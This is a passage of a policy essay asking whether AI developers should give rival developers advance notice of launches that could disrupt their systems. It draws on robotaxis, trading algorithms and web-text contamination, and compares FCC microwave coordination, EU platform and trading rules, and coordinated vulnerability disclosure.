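The first four premises are factual, and the last turns them into a duty. That last premise is easy to accept in simple cases, such as when a company closes a lane to repair a pipe. The company should put up a sign, even if it is entitled to close the lane. The premise is harder to accept when the burden of giving notice is nearly as large as the harm it would prevent, so a cautious version would apply only where that burden is small.

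Few people seem to have argued for or against a duty to give advance notice between competing AI developers. Most proposals concern people who already depend on the developer. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) recommends that developers give as much notice as practicable, such as three months, before retiring a model that others have built products on. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring developers to share information about a model with companies that modify it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers of AI assistants have a continuing duty to tell their users about material changes, including model updates and changes to an assistant's memory or persona.

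A rival has no contract with the developer and doesn't use its product. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) comes closer to the rival's case because it covers reporting to other developers as well as to governments, including whether the two should receive information at different times. But it mainly covers the risks of the most advanced models, and a navigation app that isn't advanced can still disrupt another.

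*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that if a country changes the layout of its licence plates, the developer of a plate-reading system should be responsible for issuing an updated version. That seems right, but the developer can reasonably take on this responsibility because a government normally gives notice of a new plate before cars carry it.

### Whose losses count

The most obvious objection to a duty of advance notice is that nobody is entitled to an unchanging environment. A company that trains a model on last year's data takes the risk that this year will be different, and it can't demand that competitors stop deploying new systems. This is a good objection to letting companies veto each other's launches, but a company that gives notice can still launch without anyone's permission.

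The argument for advance notice has to rest on harm to third parties. When a lender's better model attracts the safest borrowers, a rival lender loses money but isn't owed a warning, because competition is meant to let companies win customers by offering them something better. But when a driverless car hits a pedestrian because it misjudged a new kind of vehicle, the harm falls on someone outside the competition.

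Hiring falls in between. An employer whose screening model relies on cover letters will choose worse candidates after a letter-writing tool appears. The employer bears that loss, but applicants who wrote good letters themselves may also lose interviews. Their losses are smaller than an injury and spread over many people.

The affected developer can protect the public by withdrawing its system, which would turn the public harm back into a commercial loss, but only once it knows the system is failing. Advance notice protects people between the other system's launch and that discovery. It therefore matters most where the first few errors can be serious, as on roads, or where errors take years to appear, as with loans.

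Notice could also make developers careless. If they come to expect a warning before every change, they may build systems that fail when a change comes without one. A duty to give notice therefore shouldn't reduce the recipient's duty to monitor its system and make it robust.

### Two developers with half the information each

A duty to give advance notice can't cover effects that developers can't foresee, and they often can't foresee how their systems will affect other people's. In 2022, for example, OpenAI could hardly have warned the makers of speech recognisers that some podcast speakers would start saying "delve".

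A duty to give advance notice can cover failures that neither developer could predict alone. A robotaxi company knows how its new cars give way on a narrow street, and a rival knows what its own model predicts oncoming cars will do, but neither company has both pieces of information. The first company can meet the duty without foreseeing the failure. It only needs to foresee that its cars will regularly meet the rival's, and to describe its cars well enough for the rival to check its model against them.

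American radio rules, set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), divide the work in a similar way. Under the FCC's *Frequency coordination procedures* (2018), a company planning a microwave link (a fixed radio connection between two antennas) first has to choose sites and equipment that its own analysis suggests will avoid excessive interference. It then sends the technical details to other users whom the link could affect. They compare the details with their own equipment and must describe any likely interference in writing.

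### Trade secrets and competition law

Giving rivals advance notice may reveal something valuable. A robotaxi company would mostly reveal its launch date and service area, which everyone will know on the first day anyway. It loses a few weeks of secrecy and perhaps a chance to surprise its competitors. It doesn't have to reveal its software, because rivals only need to know how the cars will behave.

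In trading, the timing can be the whole secret. Suppose a fund plans to sell 30,000 shares, and every 10,000 shares that anyone sells lower the price by 10 cents. If rivals read its notice and sell 20,000 shares first, the fund gets 20 cents less for each of its own, a loss of $6,000. The figures are invented, but any seller who has to announce its orders faces this problem. (Some large sellers announce a sale voluntarily in the hope of attracting buyers. They can judge for themselves when that pays.)

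Advance notice can also raise a problem under competition law, because rivals who tell each other their future plans can use the information to avoid competing, for example by each staying out of the other's cities. The risk is greatest for the facts that would be most useful. In the navigation example, the older apps need to know how many drivers the newcomer expects, but that number is also commercially valuable to them as rivals.

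A public authority could receive the figures and pass on only what the others need. The navigation apps could manage with an estimate of the total share of drivers who will follow any app's forecast, without seeing each competitor's sales plan. Companies could also leave out prices and expansion plans, and give notice of decisions they have already made instead of discussing when each should launch.

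The same caution applies to retraining. The three apps would stabilize if they took turns retraining, but a private agreement among competitors about release dates looks more suspicious than a public calendar showing when each app was last retrained.

### When a notice is worth reading

Whether notice costs less than the harm depends on how many people have to read it. If $p$ is the probability that a deployment will cause harm without notice, $H$ the size of that harm in dollars, and $q$ the share of it that notice would prevent, then notice is worthwhile when

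$$p\,q\,H > c_s + n\,c_r$$

Here $c_s$ is the sender's cost, $n$ is the number of recipients, and $c_r$ is each recipient's cost of reading and acting on the notice.

Suppose a new robotaxi service has a 5% chance of causing \$10 million of harm through other companies' cars, and advance notice would prevent 40% of that harm, for an expected benefit of \$200,000. If the notice costs the sender \$20,000 and each of three rivals spends \$30,000 on extra tests, the total cost is \$110,000, so the notice is worth sending. For a routine software update with a 0.1% chance of the same harm, the expected benefit is only \$4,000. Even a brief notice that cost the sender \$2,000 and each rival \$1,000 would cost \$5,000 in total, which is more than the benefit.

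These numbers are guesses, and any real estimate of $H$ would have to put a value on injuries. But they suggest that a duty to give notice should cover launches and large changes in behaviour, and exclude most updates.

Too many notices also make the useful ones less effective. If four companies in one city each announce an update every two weeks, each company receives 78 notices a year from the other three. Engineers who find nothing relevant in the first 70 may not read the next one carefully, which lowers $q$ for all of them.

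The FCC's procedures address part of this problem. A company that changes its plans after coordination has to notify even the parties the change couldn't affect, but it also tells them that it thinks they don't need to respond, so they can deal with the notice in seconds. AI developers could similarly state at the top of a notice which kinds of system might need new tests.

### What existing notice rules require

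Microwave coordination is the closest existing model for notice between competitors. Before applying for a licence, a company has to contact existing licensees and earlier applicants in the area whose equipment could affect the new link or be affected by it. The company tells them the link's location, frequencies, power, antenna type and beam direction. Recipients have 30 days to report a problem. If they don't reply, the company may apply anyway.

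Recipients can't simply block the link, but they don't have to redesign it for the applicant. If a conflict remains, the applicant has to explain it in the application, and the regulator can order changes after a hearing. If the applicant doesn't file the application or renew the notice within six months, recipients may assume it has dropped the plan. CustomsMobile, which republishes American regulations, still listed the section in May 2025.

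Advance notice is easier in radio licensing than it would be for most AI systems. Every user has a licence, so the applicant can find out whom to contact, and engineers can calculate interference from a short list of numbers. Licensees also have a right to protection from harmful interference, whereas no AI developer has a right to a stable data distribution. The radio rules therefore show that competitors can exchange technical details before a launch, but not that AI developers owe each other the same protection.

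European rules on trading algorithms rely more on testing than on notice. *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms* requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify its home regulator and the regulator of the exchange. The home regulator may ask for a description of the firm's strategies, limits, controls and tests. Rival firms receive neither the notice nor the description. The notice covers the firm's use of algorithmic trading in general, so the firm doesn't have to notify regulators of each new program.

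The testing rules apply to individual programs. According to *General organisational requirements*, a firm must test each program before deploying or substantially updating it, using a method designed to ensure that the program behaves as intended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also set limits in advance on the program's orders and positions, and record who made and approved each material change.

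Even these tests give little information about how two firms' programs will affect each other. The test with the exchange's system checks basics such as whether the program handles the exchange's data correctly. Firms also have to test their systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months, but a system that copes with that volume can still react badly to a rival's strategy.

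Retraining raises the question of what counts as a new program. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider new tests. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The briefing isn't binding, but a duty to give notice raises the same problem. If the duty covered only large updates, a company could make a large change in twenty small steps and never announce it.

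EU Regulation 2019/1150 requires an online marketplace to tell the businesses that sell through it about proposed changes to its terms. It must wait at least 15 days before applying them, and longer if sellers need time for technical adaptations. A change made without the required notice is void. The marketplace can skip the waiting period if another law requires it to make the change sooner, or if it has to respond to an unforeseen and imminent danger such as fraud or malware.

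These rules may be repealed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and many national delegations objected that the package came without an impact assessment, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026). The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament still had no position four days later, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

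Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands defend the notice period in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*. They argue that businesses would lose their warning of changed terms and their right to leave before the changes apply. Under the Commission's proposal, a separate 30-day notice before a platform expels a seller would survive until the end of 2032, but the 15-day notice of changed terms would not. The four governments also point to a growing number of complaints about platforms that break the rules. These complaints show that sellers value the rules, but not how often 15 days' notice was enough to prevent a loss.

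Software security has an established custom, coordinated disclosure, for handling flaws that would be dangerous to publicize immediately. Someone who finds a flaw in another company's product reports it to that company privately, allows time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. In a launch notice, by contrast, a developer tells other companies about its own product.

AI developers could use both. A robotaxi company that discovers in simulation that its cars get stuck when they meet a competitor's should tell the competitor, even if neither has launched anything new. It should do so privately at first if a prankster could exploit the problem to block a street.

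| Arrangement | Who receives the information | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| New US microwave links | Other users and applicants who could be affected | 30 days to respond |
| EU trading algorithms | Regulators | No general waiting period for rivals |
| Changes to EU platform terms | Businesses that sell through the platform | At least 15 days |
| Coordinated disclosure of a software flaw | The product's maker, then the public | Often 90 days |

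Of these arrangements, only microwave coordination routinely informs competitors before a launch.

### Permits, early access and marking for AI

To get permits, robotaxi companies already disclose much of the information that rivals would need. When California opened its roads to driverless tests in 2018, it required companies to notify local authorities in writing of the roads, dates, hours and number of vehicles. Companies didn't have to send these details to other robotaxi operators, but an agency that has such information could forward it to every company with cars in the area.

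Information sharing before the release of general-purpose AI models has mostly concerned dangerous abilities. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) reviews three sources of this sharing: legal requirements, voluntary commitments such as those the White House obtained in July 2023, and the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves. Some arrangements also give governments or security teams early access to the model itself, so they can look for dangerous abilities or repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model.

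Early access to a new model helps with distribution shift only when the recipients run the systems that the model could affect. A security team can use the model to find the kinds of attack that its detection software would miss, and retrain that software before the release. But a government laboratory that tests whether the model can help make weapons learns nothing about how it will change job applications or product reviews. The companies that rely on those texts usually get access on the same day as everyone else.

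The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content helps later developers recognise it, but only after a system's release. Shortly before the duty took effect, a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert lists that law as in force since July 27. Neither high-risk classification nor the marking duty requires a developer to warn competitors before a launch.

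### Where the argument succeeds

The argument for advance notice is strongest for robotaxis. Only a few companies run them in any one city, so a newcomer can identify everyone it would need to notify. Its cars will certainly meet theirs, a car that wrongly predicts another's movements can injure people, and much of the useful information becomes public on launch day anyway. A company should therefore tell the other operators before it opens a service in their city or substantially changes how its cars merge or give way.

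Advance notice would help most where the problem is a bad forecast. If the cars in the Austin standoff had incompatible rules about who goes first, notice alone would not have ended the standoff, though it would have given the companies a reason to test how their cars interact and agree on a rule.

Thirty days' notice may be too short for a complete response. A company that needs 21 days to test a new version of its driving software, for example, would have nine days left to build it. But it could use the thirty days to simulate encounters with the new cars, and plan to keep its own cars off the narrowest streets for the first weeks after the new cars arrive.

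The argument for advance notice fails for trading firms. When other traders use up a signal, the loss falls mostly on the firms that relied on it, and the market as a whole often gains from more accurate prices. Notifying rivals would also be expensive for the sender and could move prices. If several funds learned that another was about to sell a large portfolio, they might all try to sell first and cause the price drop they feared.

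Market crashes harm the public, so developers' duty has to take a form other than notifying each other. They can give sensitive details to exchanges and regulators, who can receive them without trading on them. But exchanges and regulators often couldn't predict how thousands of programs will interact either, so order limits and circuit breakers protect the public better than notice does.

The harm that rival recommender systems do to each other is mostly commercial. A music service that changes its rankings may alter what listeners save to their playlists, and so what a competitor later learns about them. The likely result is a few worse recommendations, so requiring advance notice would be excessive.

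A platform owes more to the people who depend on it. A seller may use its own AI system to set prices or forecast sales, and a new ranking algorithm can make those forecasts wrong overnight. The EU rules require platforms to describe the main factors in their rankings and to announce changes to their terms. But they don't seem to require notice when a platform retrains its ranking model without changing the terms or those factors.

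They would not have helped the employers on Freelancer.com either. The notice rule protects businesses that use a platform to offer goods or services to consumers, whereas these employers were hiring. Launching a writing tool also need not change anyone's terms. Still, the platform could have told the employers with little effort, and they had no other way to know why well-matched letters had become less informative about applicants. An employer with a screening model could then have given letters less weight before rejecting anyone because of them.

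Almost none of the argument applies to web text. The people affected include every company that will ever train on the text, and nobody could list them because some don't exist yet. The shift builds up over years from many companies' models and millions of users' decisions, and no single launch causes most of it. A month's warning would also be useless, because language model developers already know that the web contains machine-written text and need to know which pages it is on.

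In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues come closest to arguing that developers owe each other advance notice. They argue that established AI companies contaminate the data newcomers have to train on, while keeping large collections of data from before 2022 for themselves. Companies with more popular products may cause more of this contamination. They compare the older data to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which manufacturers of sensitive instruments needed because later steel was slightly radioactive.

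Their remedies don't include advance notice. They propose that holders of large uncontaminated datasets give newcomers access for reasonable compensation, and that a trustee store the remaining pre-2022 data and add whatever human text it can verify. They support marking, but find the EU's existing data-quality duties insufficient because they apply to AI developers and not to those who supply the data.

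These proposals suit the problem better than notice would, but they have drawbacks. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that a central archive would be a tempting target for hackers and a risk to privacy. They also think competition law would rarely force a company to share, since a newcomer would have to prove dominance and abuse in a long case against a much richer opponent.

The size of the disadvantage is also disputed. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* accepts that AI-generated text can degrade models trained on it, but argues that developers can get data from open sources and commercial markets, and that synthetic data and more efficient training reduce how much they need. The experiments on model collapse partly support both sides. A newcomer that can get enough human text has little reason to fear that its models will degrade without limit, but it may have to pay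 for text that older competitors collected for free. This competitive disadvantage is a better reason to give newcomers access to old data than to impose a general duty to warn.

### Alternatives to sending a notice

The easiest alternative is a public change log, where a developer records each release and what it changed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* recommends clear version numbers for models, which would let outsiders tell one release from the next. With a change log, the developer doesn't have to decide who might be affected or exchange private information with a competitor.

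A log also helps after a shift. A developer that sees its errors rise on May 3 can look for a release on that date, and comparing cities with and without a launch requires knowing exactly when the launch happened. A log is much less useful as a warning, because the affected developer has to find the right entry among thousands. American radio rules combine a log with direct notice for one type of transmitter. Its operators must notify certain satellite companies before building an antenna and keep a website listing the antennas they plan to put into service within a year.

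Labels reach people the sender could never identify, such as anyone who sees a lamp on a car or finds a watermark in a text, even years later. But a label appears at the same time as the system, so it gives people no time to prepare, and most labels don't show recent changes to the system.

Developers can use a shared test environment, such as a common simulator for robotaxis, to find out how their systems interact without having to describe them. European trading firms may already use test environments that an exchange provides. Running several firms' programs together there would go further, but firms would worry that repeated tests might reveal their strategies. Shared testing suits robotaxis better because their developers have less to lose when a rival correctly predicts what the cars will do.

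Notice through a regulator reduces the problems of secrecy and competition law, but it adds delay and depends on staff who understand what they receive. Under the trading rules, a regulator can also hold descriptions of two firms' strategies without ever comparing them. To pass warnings on, a regulator needs a mandate to do so, the power to share the information, and a deadline.

These methods work best together. For robotaxis, a permit agency could forward a short notice, the companies could test the new cars' behaviour in a simulator, and a public log could record later changes. For web text, developers would have to rely almost entirely on marking AI-generated text and on access to older data.

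### A minimal notice

A useful notice can be much shorter than the technical file for a microwave link. It would need to contain:

- who is deploying the system, with a contact who can answer technical questions
- when and where the deployment starts, and how long the notice remains valid
- which kinds of AI system are likely to meet it or use data it has changed
- what it will do differently from people, or from the version it replaces
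- how others can recognise it
- roughly how large the deployment will be, if a regulator can pass this on lawfully

A robotaxi company might write: "From March 1, our driverless taxis will carry passengers in the city centre between 6 a.m. and midnight. On streets with room for only one car, they stop at the last gap and wait for up to 20 seconds before reversing. Companies whose vehicles predict oncoming traffic may want to test this. The taxis are white and show a turquoise light while driving themselves."

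A competitor could simulate the car's behavior from these few sentences without learning anything about the company's code, customers or plans for other cities. The simulation might be wrong, since a sentence about waiting doesn't specify how quickly the car brakes. The contact person could answer that, or the company could supply a few recorded examples.

If a company changes its plan, its new notice should point out what differs from the old one, as the FCC requires. An urgent safety repair shouldn't wait for the notice period to end. The company could install it immediately and tell the others the same day what changed, including whether its cars will now stop in places where they used to keep moving.
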